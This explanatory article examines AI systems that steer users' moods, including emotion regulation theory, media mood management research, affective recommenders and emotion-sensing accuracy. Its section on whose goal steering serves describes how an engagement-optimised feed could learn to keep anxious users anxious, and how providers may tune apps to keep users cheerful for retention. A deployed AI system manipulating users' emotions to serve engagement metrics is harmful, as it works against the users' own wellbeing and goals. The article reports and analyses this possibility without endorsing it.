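# AI systems that steer moods and people's ability to regulate their own emotions

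## What emotion regulation is and what counts as steering a mood

Emotion regulation is what people do to change which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they feel and show them. A speaker who breathes slowly before walking on stage is regulating an emotion, and so is a parent who hides a bad day at work from the children. Research on the subject grew out of early psychoanalytic writing on psychological defences and later work on stress and coping. The field now produces tens of thousands of new publications a year, according to Petrova and Gross in *Emotion Regulation in Self and Others*.

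Friends and music have long helped people manage their feelings. Music apps, video feeds and chatbots, unlike a record, select or generate the next piece of content for each user, sometimes using an estimate of how that user feels. Mood steering means selecting or generating content that shifts a user's mood, whether the shift is the system's goal or a by-product.

Suppose a woman argues with her manager, comes home anxious and opens a music app, a video feed or a chatbot on her phone. An hour later she feels calmer, which we can learn by asking her. It is harder to say whether she regulated her emotions or the app did, whose purpose the calm served, and whether she would cope better or worse next time without her phone.

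### Emotions, moods and two scales

Petrova and Gross describe an emotion as a cycle. A person attends to some part of a real or imagined situation and appraises that part, judging what it implies for her goals. She responds with a feeling, bodily changes and behaviour, and her response alters the situation, so the cycle can start again. After the row, the woman's mind keeps going back to one remark, she takes it to mean that her job is at risk, and her heart races. A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and often has no clear trigger. The woman is in a mood if she is still gloomy on Thursday, and about everything.

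Two scales help describe both kinds of state. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review that follows the psychologist James Russell's framework, describes elation as pleasant and high in arousal, and calm as pleasant and low in arousal. Distress and anger are unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness and lethargy are unpleasant and low in arousal. If a slow playlist works, it moves the woman from distress towards calm.

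The scales don't record what a feeling is about. Distress and anger score similarly on both, so a woman afraid for her job and a woman furious with her manager can get much the same two numbers despite having quite different problems. Some psychologists also doubt that arousal is a fundamental part of feeling, a reservation that appears in *Conscious experience and emotion*.

Researchers disagree about whether changing a mood counts as emotion regulation. In *Adolescent digital emotion regulation*, Hollenstein and Faulkner (2024) say it does not, because a person must be aiming at a specific emotion and acting directly on their appraisals, expression or bodily arousal. Playing cheerful songs all weekend to lift a flat mood would not count. Petrova and Gross treat mood regulation and emotion regulation as closely related forms of affect regulation, and think the two may share many of the same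 mechanisms. The term "mood steering" is loose enough to cover both, but a finding about ten minutes of anxiety may not apply to a low mood that lasts a week.

### Where in an emotion a person can intervene

James Gross, a psychologist at Stanford, developed the process model, which sorts the many things people do about their feelings into five families of strategies, based on when in the emotional cycle they take effect. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, illustrated most of these families with a student facing a big exam.

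Situation selection comes earliest. For example, a student with an exam coming up has dinner with a friend who always makes her laugh and skips the last-minute study session with other nervous students. Situation modification changes a situation she is already in, as when the friend asks whether she is ready and she makes it clear that she would rather talk about something else. Attentional deployment changes what she attends to. It includes distraction, and Gross's example is counting ceiling tiles when a conversation becomes upsetting. Cognitive change alters what the situation means to her. Its best-studied form is reappraisal, changing a feeling by thinking about the situation differently, as when she reminds herself that it's only a test. Response modulation acts on the emotion once it is under way. For example, she might hide her embarrassment after failing the exam, or someone might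 take beta blockers to slow a racing heart.

According to the model, strategies that act early should have different effects from those that act late. Gross tested this with a short film of an arm amputation. He randomly assigned viewers to think about the film in a way that made them feel nothing (reappraisal), to hide their reactions, or just to watch. Both instructed groups showed less disgust than the viewers who just watched. The reappraisal group also felt less disgust, while those who hid their reactions felt just as much, and their sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action, became more active than in either other group. People told to feel nothing may report feeling nothing whether or not it is true. But other researchers later measured how strongly people startled at a burst of noise, which is harder to fake, and found that reappraisal reduced this response too.

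Results like these led researchers to favor reappraisal over suppression, the hiding of feelings. According to *Emotional Expressive Flexibility and Mental Health*, the field has since moved from ranking strategies to asking which one fits which moment. Slovak, Antle and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Emotion Regulation Interventions*, report that reappraisal works well for milder feelings and over the long term, while shifting attention often works better when feelings are intense. It is less clear how a person's control over a situation should affect the choice. Petrova and Gross suggest changing the situation when a person can improve it, and changing how they think about it when they can do little else. *Repetitive negative thinking as a transdiagnostic bridge between childhood trauma and depression* instead describes reappraisal as suited to stress that a person can control, and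 acceptance to stress that they can't. Designers therefore have no agreed rules for programming the right strategy for every situation.

The woman has already done situation selection herself by picking up her phone. Once she opens a video feed, it works mainly on her attention. Music can also hold her attention, and it may act on her body too. A chatbot can offer her a reappraisal, for instance that the manager had a bad week and snapped at everyone. All three are weakest at situation modification. A playlist can't resolve the argument, though a chatbot could help her write to the manager. In a review of research on technology for emotion regulation, Slovak and colleagues found that purpose-built tools such as biofeedback games and devices that pace the user's breathing by touch, by contrast, mostly target response modulation.

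### Four decisions and who makes them

The extended process model adds to the five families of strategy the decisions involved in using them. It has four stages: identification (noticing that a feeling needs changing), selection (choosing a strategy), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (checking whether it works). Each stage can fail separately. The table adapts examples of these failures from Slovak and colleagues to the woman and her phone.

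| Stage | What she has to decide | How it can go wrong | What software can do in her place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Whether to do anything about the feeling | She does not realise that she is lashing out, or she fights every flicker of unease | Estimate her mood and offer something unasked |
| Choosing | Which strategy to use | She knows only one or two, such as bottling things up | Pick the song, the clip or the exercise |
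| Carrying out | What exactly to do | She tries to see the row differently and can find no other way to see it | Supply the distraction, or the words of a reappraisal |
| Monitoring | Whether to continue, switch or stop | She gives up on something that was about to work, or goes on brooding | Track her reactions and change the content |

A person who wants to regulate a partner's emotions, rather than their own, must first infer what the partner is feeling, as *People with higher relationship satisfaction use more humor, valuing, and receptive listening* explains. An app that acts unasked must do the same with less information.

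The outsider's share of the work varies a great deal. Petrova and Gross describe a daughter who asks her mother about a stressful situation at school. The mother can suggest another way of looking at it, but this works only if the daughter is willing and able to take up the suggestion. Or the mother can change the situation herself, with little or no involvement from the daughter. Apps vary similarly. The woman still has to believe a reappraisal that a chatbot writes for her, while a feed of funny videos requires almost no effort from her.

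Monitoring may be the stage of emotion regulation that people most easily hand over without meaning to. *The Role of Cognitive Effort in Emotion Regulation* describes it as hard work, in which a person keeps comparing how she feels with how she wants to feel while keeping distractions away from the goal. A feed that starts the next clip automatically gives her little occasion to ask whether she is calm enough to stop. The feed does some monitoring too, but it may track whether she is still watching rather than how she feels.

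### What a person can do without the system

Regulatory capacity is a person's ability to manage her own emotions without the AI system. It includes noticing an emotion, choosing a suitable strategy, carrying it out and adjusting it. It helps to separate this capacity into awareness, range, flexibility and confidence, because an app could strengthen one while another weakens.

Awareness is the ability to notice a feeling and tell what it is. The woman needs to recognise that the tightness in her chest is fear about her job, not an effect of the coffee. Range is the number of strategies she can carry out, which is smaller than the number she has heard of. Slovak and colleagues treat emotion regulation as a skill that takes practice. They compare telling an angry person to calm down and breathe to telling a child to keep their balance on a first bicycle ride down a hill. Emotions are hard to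 summon on demand, so people have to practise while they are upset, or in an exercise that upsets them.

Flexibility is matching the strategy to the situation. The standard account is Bonanno and Burton's *Regulatory Flexibility* (2013). Teachers College, Columbia University's *FlexEMA Study* lists its components: reading correctly what a situation demands, having different strategies to draw on, and checking whether the chosen one is working and changing it if not. Range here means having different strategies to draw on, so only the reading and the checking are specific to flexibility.

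Confidence is the belief that one can cope. *Emotion Transfer, Emotion Regulation, and Empathy-Related Processes in Physician-Patient Interactions* lists emotional awareness and the belief that emotions can change among the factors that may help people regulate their emotions. Petrova and Gross report growing agreement that beliefs about emotion shape decisions at all four stages of regulation. For example, a woman who believes that only an app can calm her has no reason to try anything else, even something she would be good at.

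*Capacity and tendency* (Silvers and Moreira, 2019) distinguishes how well someone can use a strategy from how inclined she is to use it. Researchers usually test ability by instructing people to reappraise and comparing the feelings they report with those in a control condition, while they often study habits with questionnaires. Several studies have failed to find a strong link between the two for reappraisal, and adults with mental disorders often show normal ability in the laboratory but struggle in daily life. So the woman's nightly use of the app is evidence about her habits, but it is little evidence of how well she could regulate her emotions without it if she had to.

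Feeling better doesn't show that she regulated her own emotions, either. She could be calm because she regulated her anxiety well, because the manager texted an apology, because she never gets very anxious, or because the app calmed her. Silvers and Moreira raise a version of this problem for brain-imaging studies, where activity that accompanies milder distress may reflect weaker reactions rather than regulation.

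Relief now can also cause harm later. Gross gives the example of a shy person who avoids company and feels less anxious as a result, but ends up isolated. Watching one episode after another might help someone through the evening after a setback but harm her if she spends the month that way. Some unpleasant feelings are also worth having. People sometimes work up their anger before a confrontation, and a parent may want a child who has hit a sibling to feel guilty. *Everyday music listening and affect regulation*, a study of people with MP3 players, points out that emotions inform us about our surroundings and that people need sorrow as well as joy to learn. The woman's anxiety might be a correct signal that she should talk to her manager before Friday, and an evening of music could remove the anxiety without solving the problem. Someone who regulates her emotions well will sometimes leave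 one alone, and a chart of her mood would then look like that of someone who is coping badly.

### Whose goal the steering serves

Extrinsic regulation is the regulation of a person's emotions by someone or something else. Petrova and Gross now prefer "other-focused", because "extrinsic" already has a meaning in research on motivation, but the older term is still common. With either term, psychologists require a goal. *Emotionally Intelligent People Use More High-Engagement and Less Low-Engagement Processes* defines extrinsic regulation as an action performed to influence the course of another person's emotion. Petrova and Gross give the example of a boy who learns, moments before a friend's party, that his dream college has turned him down. The company may cheer him up, but if nobody there was trying to, even implicitly, it doesn't count as extrinsic regulation.

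Whether software is regulating a user's emotions depends on the goal that people gave it. Sometimes the user sets the goal, as when someone taps "calm" in a music app and it plays slow songs. Sometimes the provider sets it. A company might tune its app to keep users cheerful because it expects cheerful users to renew their subscriptions. A video feed that selects clips to maximise viewing time has no goal for the user's mood but changes it as a by-product. Strictly speaking, this is mood steering but not emotion regulation.

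A by-product can be large and systematic. If anxious people watch for longer, a system that learns from viewing time can learn to select clips that keep them anxious, even though no engineer programmed it to. This case is slightly hard to fit into the psychologists' definition, because nobody at the party was measuring anything and adjusting the guests in response. Cases between people can be unclear too. *Interpersonal Emotion Regulation* uses the goal to distinguish regulation from emotional contagion, in which people catch feelings from others. The two can look the same from outside, and researchers disagree over whether the goal has to be conscious.

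People can also have mixed goals when they regulate someone else's emotions. In another of Petrova and Gross's examples, a parent distracts a child from a frightening scene in a film, largely to avoid spending the rest of a relaxing evening consoling the child. The child benefits even though the parent had a selfish reason. A company that calms its users in order to keep them is in much the same position, and there may be nothing wrong with that. But Petrova and Gross also point out that regulators can have goals that conflict with those of the person whose emotions they regulate. The woman on the sofa can't tell which situation she is in from how calm she feels, because that depends on what the system's makers designed it to maximise.

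### Support, substitution, erosion, reliance and dependence

Support is outside help that leaves a person able to do more on their own. Childhood is the model case. Infants cannot calm themselves, so a caregiver does it for them, for example by touch. As the child grows, the parent does less and the child does more, which Petrova and Gross describe as scaffolding. A chatbot would be supporting the woman if, after some weeks of talking through bad days with it, she could find another way of seeing an argument without its help.

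Substitution is outside help that regulates a person's emotions for them, whether or not they lose any ability as a result. Most of it is harmless, and some of it is kind. Designers seem usually to have had substitution in mind. In 31 of the 36 articles that Slovak and colleagues examined, the researchers assumed that the benefit would end if their system were taken away. This assumption doesn't imply that participants became less able to regulate their own emotions, and the same review found very little evidence on long-term effects of any kind.

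Erosion is a decline in a person's capacity to regulate emotions, caused by repeated substitution. It is much harder to show than substitution because it requires evidence that the capacity declined over time and that substitution caused the decline. The psychologists Hollenstein and Faulkner describe two open possibilities for adolescents. Digital options could widen a teenager's choice of strategies and make her more flexible. They could also be so much easier than the alternatives that she relies on a few strategies and avoids the difficult ones, which would delay skills she needs face to face. Failing to acquire a skill is not strictly erosion, but it also leaves her without the skill.

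Reliance is turning to a system regularly to deal with feelings. Dependence is reliance that is hard to reduce, or that causes distress or harm when the system is absent or the person overuses it. If the woman plays the same songs after every bad day but gets by for a week while her phone is being repaired, she relies on the app but is not dependent on it. If she has tried to cut down and failed, or lies awake whenever the app is unavailable, she is dependent. Even then, her capacity to regulate her emotions may not have fallen. She might reappraise well when a researcher asks her to, but never think of doing it at home.

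## How people choose media to manage their own moods

In most laboratory studies of emotion regulation, a researcher tells people which strategy to use. At home people choose for themselves, and many deal with a bad evening by watching or listening to something. Media psychologists have studied that choice since the 1970s, often by leaving a volunteer with a television or a list of songs and secretly timing how long they spend on each option. An app that selects content to suit a mood takes over this choice, so it helps to know how people make it and how well it works.

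### Mood management theory

The media psychologist Dolf Zillmann set out mood management theory in 1988, starting from the premise that people seek pleasure and avoid discomfort. As Zillmann explains in *Mood Effects and Media Exposure*, people tend to arrange their surroundings so that bad moods are short and mild and good moods are long and strong. The theory covers surroundings of every kind, but most of the research is about entertainment, which is easy to change.

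Four properties of a song or programme determine its likely effect on a mood. Excitatory potential is how far it raises or lowers arousal. The theory predicts that a bored person will want a car chase and a stressed person something slow. Absorption potential is how firmly it holds attention. Pisinger, in a master's thesis on the theory, explains that a mood lasts while the person keeps going back over its cause, and that absorbing content interrupts this. Semantic affinity is how closely the content resembles the cause of the mood, so someone who has just argued with their manager would be expected to avoid an office drama. Hedonic valence is how pleasant the content is, and people in a bad mood are expected to pick something more pleasant than they feel.

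These properties can work against each other. A thriller about a ruthless boss would hold the woman's attention better than a film about otters, but it would also keep reminding her of work.

Zillmann thinks that people usually don't know they are doing any of this, and that they learn by something close to trial and error. Someone in a bad mood tries things more or less at random. When one of them brings relief, the relief leaves a trace in memory that makes the person more likely to turn to the same thing next time. In one study Zillmann cites, women preferred comedy more strongly just before and during menstruation than at other times in the cycle, apparently without noticing the change. If the theory is right about this, asking people why they chose a programme won't reveal much, which is why the experimenters hid their timers.

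### What the experiments found

The best-known test is an experiment that Jennings Bryant and Zillmann published in 1984. They made some volunteers bored and others stressed, then let them watch television in private, with a choice of three exciting and three relaxing programmes. The bored viewers preferred the exciting programmes, as the theory predicts. Zillmann later wrote that the stressed viewers preferred the relaxing ones, but according to another account they split their time about equally between the two kinds. The result for boredom is therefore more secure than the result for stress.

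Silvia Knobloch and Zillmann ran a similar test with music in 2002. They put people into a bad, neutral or good mood and gave them a computer with a set of chart songs, some of which were energetic and joyful and others neither. The volunteers could switch songs whenever they liked, and the software recorded how long they played each one. People in a bad mood listened to the energetic, joyful songs for longer than people in a good mood did.

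Other results fit the theory badly, and one of them predates it. Zillmann, Hezel and Medoff, in *The Effect of Affective States on Selective Exposure to Televised Entertainment Fare*, let people choose between situation comedy, a game show, an action drama and not watching. People in a negative state watched less comedy than people in a neutral one. A defender of the theory could reply that a lot of situation comedy consists of people insulting each other, which may remind someone who is already upset of their own troubles. But a defender who can appeal to any of four properties can explain many results after the fact.

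Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally modeling mood management theory*, tried to remove some of that slack by writing part of the theory as equations. They assumed that the value of a film to a viewer is a weighted sum:

value = (weight on arousal × arousal of film) + (weight on valence × valence of film)

They then used the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick choices between two options. In this model, evidence builds up noisily over time until it reaches a boundary for one option, and the person chooses it. The average speed and direction of the build-up is called the drift rate, and Gong and colleagues set it equal to the value of film A minus the value of film B. Choices should be fast and consistent when the difference in value is large, and slow and nearly random when it is small. Researchers can therefore estimate the weights from people's choices and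 reaction times. If mood management theory is right, the drift should be towards the more pleasant film, and faster when people are in a bad mood.

In the first of three experiments, 140 students chose between one-sentence film summaries. In the other two, the researchers first used pictures to shift people's moods. In all three, people preferred unpleasant, high-arousal films, and mood did not affect their choices in the way the theory predicts. A one-line summary of a murder may sound more interesting than one of a happy marriage, and choosing a summary quickly is different from sitting through the film. However, people choose films on streaming services in roughly this way, quickly and from a line of text.

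### When people do not choose the happier option

In a study that Zillmann describes, people who had just been left by a lover said they preferred sad love songs to happy ones, while people enjoying a new romance said the opposite. Zillmann's explanation is that the heartbroken find comfort in company and find other people's happiness hard to take. On this view, they are still trying to feel better when they choose a sad song.

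Experiments that make people sad on purpose have produced more complicated results. *Re-exploring the influence of sad mood on music preference* reports three of them. Sad participants did not reliably want sad songs, but they were strongly averse to happy ones, apparently because choosing a happy song felt inappropriate. In the two experiments in *How current mood state influences song selection behaviors*, people instead rated positive songs as more desirable whatever their mood. The paper interprets this as support for mood management, but the support is weak because people who simply like pleasant songs would give the same ratings.

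The first set of results suggests that a music app that detects sadness and responds with cheerful pop would be offering what its listener least wants. Something quiet that isn't about happiness may be a better guess. However, none of these studies shows that the cheerful song would fail to cheer anyone up, and people can turn down things that would work.

A coming task can also change what people want to feel. *Mood Adjustment via Mass Communication* (Knobloch, 2003) tested this idea, called mood adjustment, with 64 students who played a card-matching game on a computer. Half saw colourful cartoon characters and were told it was a game, while the other half saw grey symbols and were told it was a task. Within each half, the cards turned back over after either one second or a tedious eight. The students then learned that they would do more of the same after a short wait, and had seven minutes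 to listen to any of eight pop songs, four of them energetic and joyful.

Over the whole seven minutes, the groups did not differ in how long they spent on the upbeat songs, contrary to what mood management theory predicts. But in the first minute, students in the task condition played upbeat music for 43 seconds on average, against 27 seconds in the game condition. Students in the task condition spent about two thirds of their time on it for the first three minutes and about one third for the next three. Knobloch interprets this as students cheering themselves up while they could and then calming down to concentrate.

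The design is open to doubt because the same card game set both the students' mood and their expectations. The bad mood may just have worn off. However, differences between the mood groups lasted the full seven minutes in the 2002 experiment, where students had no such task ahead of them. Knobloch cites this result to rule out a different explanation, that the students had run out of songs they liked. Students facing the slow task also turned back to upbeat music near the end, which is harder to explain and which nobody had predicted. Knobloch suggests that they gave up on concentrating and braced themselves for boredom.

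Anger shows the same pattern more clearly. In an experiment by Edgar O'Neal and Levi Taylor, angry men took an unusual interest in violent programmes only if they expected a chance to retaliate soon against the person who had provoked them. Otherwise, they preferred comedy. Knobloch-Westerwick (2006), the same researcher under a later name, argues that mood adjustment could also explain why men and women often use media differently when upset, since social norms differ about how each should behave. A system that tracks only someone's current mood also needs information about what they expect to do next. The woman might want something calming on Tuesday night and something rousing on Friday morning, when she has decided to confront her manager.

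People also choose media they expect to make them sad, because they want to understand something. Marie-Louise Mares and Joanne Cantor offered elderly people a choice of documentaries about old age. Lonely people preferred programmes about unhappy, lonely people, while more contented people preferred programmes about happy people. Zillmann suggests that the lonely viewers hoped to learn how to cope. Mary Beth Oliver and Arthur Raney later developed questionnaires that separate watching for fun from watching for meaning, such as wanting a film that challenges how one sees the world. People's answers may be more high-minded than what they watch. Still, a system that scores a sad documentary by viewers' mood at the end would learn to stop recommending it, even if those viewers were glad they had seen it.

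### What people do with their phones

In 2020, Greg Wadley, Wally Smith, Peter Koval and James Gross reviewed the deliberate use of technology to change feelings, which they called digital emotion regulation. They noted that most studies had looked at one technology at a time. Smith, Wadley and colleagues therefore asked 23 office workers to keep a diary of times when technology played a part in their emotional lives, for a week during a strict pandemic lockdown (*Digital Emotion Regulation in Everyday Life*, 2022). All but two reported such episodes.

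Many of these people had built up what Smith and colleagues call a toolkit, in which each item had a known effect. One played a word game with near-strangers because it was soothing and, unlike his group chats, held no emotional surprises. Another listened to a favourite childhood audiobook for comfort and a sad one when she wanted to cry. A third sometimes watched the end of a film first, to make sure it was happy. People also used media to manage each other's moods. One father showed old family videos to his overtired two-year-old, partly to prevent tension between the parents.

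The toolkits failed fairly often. One participant kept searching for pandemic news to calm her anxiety, but thought searching made it worse. Another scrolled through social media to settle her nerves before video meetings, but doubted that it helped. Sometimes the software got in the way, as when YouTube followed music that lifted a man's spirits by autoplaying music he couldn't stand. The researchers asked each person for only a handful of episodes, so the diaries show the variety of what people do but provide little evidence of how often they do it.

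*Instant Happiness*, by Shi, Koval and colleagues, measured how much of their phone time people spend managing their emotions. The researchers sent 40 people, mostly students with an average age of 25, five short surveys a day for a week, and analysed the answers of 37. Participants estimated how long they had used their phones since the last survey, and how much of that was "to shape your emotional state". By their estimates, it was 43 percent. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers had explained the idea beforehand and asked people to watch for it, and some said in interviews that they had never thought of their phone use this way. Boredom was the most common trigger, followed by stress. When people felt worse at one survey, they spent more time regulating their emotions by phone before the next, though their total phone time did not rise.

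Participants thought that using their phones to regulate their emotions worked, rating the effect at 1.6 on average on a scale from −5 (towards an unwanted emotion) to +5 (towards the desired one). But time spent regulating by phone did not predict how they felt at the next survey, about two and three-quarter hours later. An hour spent with other people in person predicted a mood about half a point better at that survey, on an eleven-point scale. The study was too small to rule out a benefit of nearly that size from the phone, but its best estimate of that benefit was close to zero.

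Shi and colleagues offer two explanations. The relief may be real but short. One woman said it usually lasted no more than an hour, after which she would pick up the phone again. Alternatively, people may say phone use helped because they don't want to think they wasted the time. Nobody measured mood in the minutes after phone use, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Recovery, avoidance and going over it again

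A break can be useful even if the better mood doesn't last. Rena Repetti studied air-traffic controllers, whose stress varies widely from day to day, and found that they tried to calm down in front of the television after hard shifts. The evening was fairly peaceful when the family let them, but friction tended to grow into arguments if the family didn't leave them alone. This doesn't prove that television prevented the arguments, because families that leave a tired person alone may be more peaceful anyway. There is experimental evidence that some media relieve stress better than others. Bowman (2012) found that a video game relieved boredom and stress better when people had more control over it, but that a game that demanded too much of them spoiled the effect.

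Recovery differs from avoidance in what happens afterwards. The woman has recovered enough to act if she watches videos for half an hour and then writes to her manager, but she is avoiding the problem if she watches them every night so as not to think about writing, even though the videos may be the same. Rumination, going over a distressing matter repeatedly without making progress, is easier to identify from the content. The participant searching for pandemic news was sustaining her worry with content about the thing that worried her, which has high semantic affinity in Zillmann's terms.

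Much of the evidence that links phones to rumination and avoidance is correlational. Shi and colleagues cite surveys in which people who habitually ruminate or hide their feelings also report heavier and more troublesome phone use. Phone use might cause rumination, rumination might drive people to their phones, or something else, such as a miserable year, might cause both. The order of events also matters. Researchers who used beepers to ask people about their moods at random moments found that particularly bad moods came before long sessions of television. Anyone who looked only at viewing time and unhappiness might have concluded that television caused the bad moods.

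In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (2024), a set of studies with more than a thousand participants, Christopher Kelly and Tali Sharot tested whether browsing affects mood, mood affects browsing, or both. People shared their browsing histories, and the researchers used software to score how negative the text of each page was. Those with worse mental health read more negative pages. This is also a correlation, but the researchers then assigned people to read either negative or neutral pages. The negative pages lowered mood, and when everyone could browse freely afterward, those who had read them chose more negative pages.

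The first step provides good evidence that what people read changes how they feel, at least briefly. The second suggests a loop in which feeling bad leads people to read more negative things, although someone who has just read about a disaster may look up more about it out of curiosity rather than low mood. The loop also fits poorly with mood management theory, which predicts that people who feel bad will look for something more pleasant. Perhaps they do so when they want entertainment but not when they want information. Zillmann accepted that the theory has limited value for news, which people want to know even when it is unpleasant.

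### When an algorithm does the choosing

In nearly all this research, people chose the media themselves. The diarists knew which game soothed them, and even people who chose comedy without realising why were drawing on what had brought them relief before. A recommender can detect the mood and choose the media for them. If the woman's music app opens with a slow song, she doesn't have to realise that she is anxious or remember what helped last time.

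Zillmann thought people learn what to choose by trying things and repeating what brought relief. Many recommenders learn in much the same way, but they count a finished song or another minute of viewing as success. Those measures often go along with relief, because people stay with music that makes them feel better. But for someone like the diarist who kept searching for pandemic news, a system that counted visits would have recorded a success even though she felt no better.

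The system may also have less information than she does about why she feels as she does and what she has to do tomorrow. But people sometimes choose badly too, as the diaries show, so outside help could still improve on their habits. Kelly and Sharot tested one form of help by adding labels to search results that showed whether a page was likely to improve the reader's mood, worsen it or leave it unchanged. People then chose more of the pages labelled as likely to help, and felt better after reading them. They still had to decide how they wanted to feel. A feed that moved the same pages to the top without telling them might improve their mood just as much, but it would give them no reason to make that decision.

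## How a system estimates a mood and selects content to change it

An affective recommender chooses items using an estimate of the user's emotion or mood. It predicts the effect of each song or video, picks one and learns from what happens next. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) covers 207 papers on systems ranging from shopping sites that mine product reviews for opinions to music players that read heart signals.

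Any step in this loop can fail. If the woman who argued with her manager opens a music app, the app might misclassify her anxiety as excitement, pick a song that has the wrong effect on her, or target a mood she doesn't want. It might also record the song as a success because she didn't skip it.

### Signals

The most direct way to find out how someone feels is to ask. The streaming service Deezer has let listeners pick one of six moods, and the Canadian company LUCID asks people to rate their valence and arousal before and after each listening session. But answering takes effort, so many systems use signals people give off without trying.

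Behaviour is the easiest signal to collect. A music app can record skips, replays and changes of volume. Hasan and Bunescu describe a system that tracked how often people pressed keys and clicked the mouse, and how long they held each one down. It then recommended music that someone had liked while typing in a similar way, without naming a mood. But the same behaviour can have different causes. A listener may skip a song because it irritates her, because she has heard it forty times this month, or because her mother is calling.

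Text carries more information. *Words to Waves* (Chavali and Menezes, 2025) presents a model trained to turn a written description of someone's feelings into valence and arousal scores, which a recommender uses to find songs that portray the same mood. If the woman writes that she is afraid of losing her job, the scores leave out the reason for her fear, but a chatbot that works from her sentence can respond to that reason.

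Some systems estimate mood from measurements of the body. In *EE-Motion* (2026), Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues built a website that connects to a consumer headband and reads electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). It estimates valence by comparing the strength of alpha waves, a slow rhythm, on the right and left sides of the forehead. It estimates arousal by dividing the strength of the faster beta waves by that of the alpha waves. The site updates both estimates eight times a second and can use the latest ones to choose songs.

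Roccotelli and colleagues call these numbers proxies "rather than validated emotion recognition". Visitors without a headband can instead drag a cursor around a chart of valence and arousal, and the recommender works the same way. It doesn't check whether an estimate is good, so the site will still recommend ten songs if the headband slips and nobody notices.

### How accurate the estimates are

Some results from wearable sensors look excellent. In *From Stress to Affect*, Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026) tested models on two public datasets, each time on a person whose data the model had not seen. In the first, 15 volunteers rested, took a standard laboratory stress test and watched comedy clips. The best model used 2.5 seconds of data to identify which of the three a volunteer was doing, with 99 percent accuracy. In the second, 48 people watched video clips and rated how they felt. The best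 model predicted whether a rating was above or below the middle of the range with 92 percent accuracy for arousal and 90 percent for valence.

These tasks are much easier than reading someone's mood at home. The first dataset compares rest with a procedure designed to be stressful, and its labels record what the volunteers were doing rather than what they felt, so a model that uses breathing and movement data may partly be detecting that someone is giving a speech. The best results required a chest sensor as well as a wristband, and few people wear a chest sensor at home.

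Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of conditions in *FEEL*, using 19 datasets of pulse and skin signals that included recordings of hospital nurses at work and students over a 13-week term. They reduced every label to high or low and scored the models with F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect model. When they trained models on one kind of dataset and tested them on another, the better results were between 0.72 and 0.81. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common.

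At least two things could explain why the scores aren't higher. Pulse and sweat may be poor indicators of whether a feeling is pleasant, since a heart can race from delight or dread. Or the sensors may be detecting something real that people report inaccurately. Singh and colleagues value body signals partly because they are harder to fake than facial expressions, but when a signal disagrees with what people say they feel, it is hard to check the signal against anything else.

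*Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) attributes much of the drop in accuracy on new people to differences in people's bodies, and argues that a model can do much better if it learns from the person wearing the device. Such a model needs to collect her data first, so it will be least reliable just after she installs the app.

It also matters whether a system estimates an emotion or a mood. Hasan and Bunescu describe a study of fashion recommendations in which data on shoppers' moods improved predictions of what they would like, while data on their momentary emotions mostly added noise. An emotion may have passed by the time the system acts on it. Hasan and Bunescu criticize some engineers for conflating the two.

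### What a song expresses and what a listener feels

A system also needs an estimate for every item it could recommend. For music, software can predict valence and arousal from the sound of a track. The scales commonly run from 1 to 9, according to *Aligning MusicLLM with Emotion using Instruction Tuning and Feedback-Driven Alignment* (2026). Other services use a scale from 0 to 1 and call arousal "energy". In a student thesis, *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (Zeng, 2025), "Numb" by Linkin Park has a valence of 0.21 and an energy of 0.87, while "I'm Yours" by Jason Mraz has a valence of 0.71 and an energy of 0.44.

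These numbers describe the recording rather than anyone's reaction to it. *MeloTune* (Xu, 2026), a paper about an iPhone music app, gives several cases where the two don't match. A loud song may have little effect on someone who has heard it hundreds of times, a funeral march can be quiet and still stir strong grief, and horror films often build tension with sparse, quiet music. Two people can also react differently to the same track if one danced to it at her wedding and the other has just got divorced.

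### Matching a mood or changing it

Once a system has a position for the listener and one for each song, it can pick the nearest song. Zeng calculates the distance like this:

distance² = (song's valence − listener's valence)² + (song's energy − listener's energy)²

Suppose the woman enters her current mood as a valence of 0.2 and an energy of 0.9. The nearest of Zeng's example songs is "Numb". If she instead enters the mood she would like to be in, say a valence of 0.7 and an energy of 0.3, the nearest is "I'm Yours". The system uses the same calculation to match her mood in the first case and to try to change it in the second.

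Zeng's thesis refers to both the user's mood and the mood the user wants. In a blind comparison, people rated songs selected based on mood higher than songs from an ordinary recommender. But Zeng measured only how much people liked the songs, not whether they felt better afterward.

Most of the systems in Hasan and Bunescu's survey give higher rankings to items that "align" with the user's current state, such as action films for someone who is excited. A few of the survey's examples aim to change that state, for instance with calming content after a stressful event or something amusing for a person who is sad. Matching a person's mood can be kinder than trying to change it, since sad people in the experiments described earlier were averse to happy songs. But designers shouldn't claim that a system improves moods if it only matches them.

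Chatbots make the same choice, but they write the content instead of picking it. *ER-EDF* (2026) describes a spoken conversation system that detects the speaker's emotion, converts it to valence and arousal, and looks up a strategy. For unpleasant feelings, the system tries to de-escalate if arousal is high, validates the feeling and offers support if arousal is moderate, and only validates the feeling if arousal is low. It responds joyfully to an excited speaker, tries to maintain milder pleasant feelings, and leaves neutral ones alone.

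This lookup decides for the user whether a feeling needs changing and which strategy to use, which are two of the decisions in the extended process model. It would calm the woman down even if she wanted to stay angry until she confronted her manager on Friday.

### How LUCID's system works

*Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of a system that tries to change moods. Two of its seven authors work for LUCID, which runs the system, and the others work at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. LUCID has a clinical app, mainly for older adults with dementia or milder cognitive problems, and a consumer app with modes for energy, focus, calm and sleep.

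The records cover 939 users, 8,784 sessions and 57,822 plays of individual songs. For each play, they show how much of the song the person played and sometimes whether they liked it. Users rated their valence and arousal before every session, but after only 5,319 of them, about 61 percent. If people who felt no better were more likely to close the app without answering, the data would make the music look more effective than it was.

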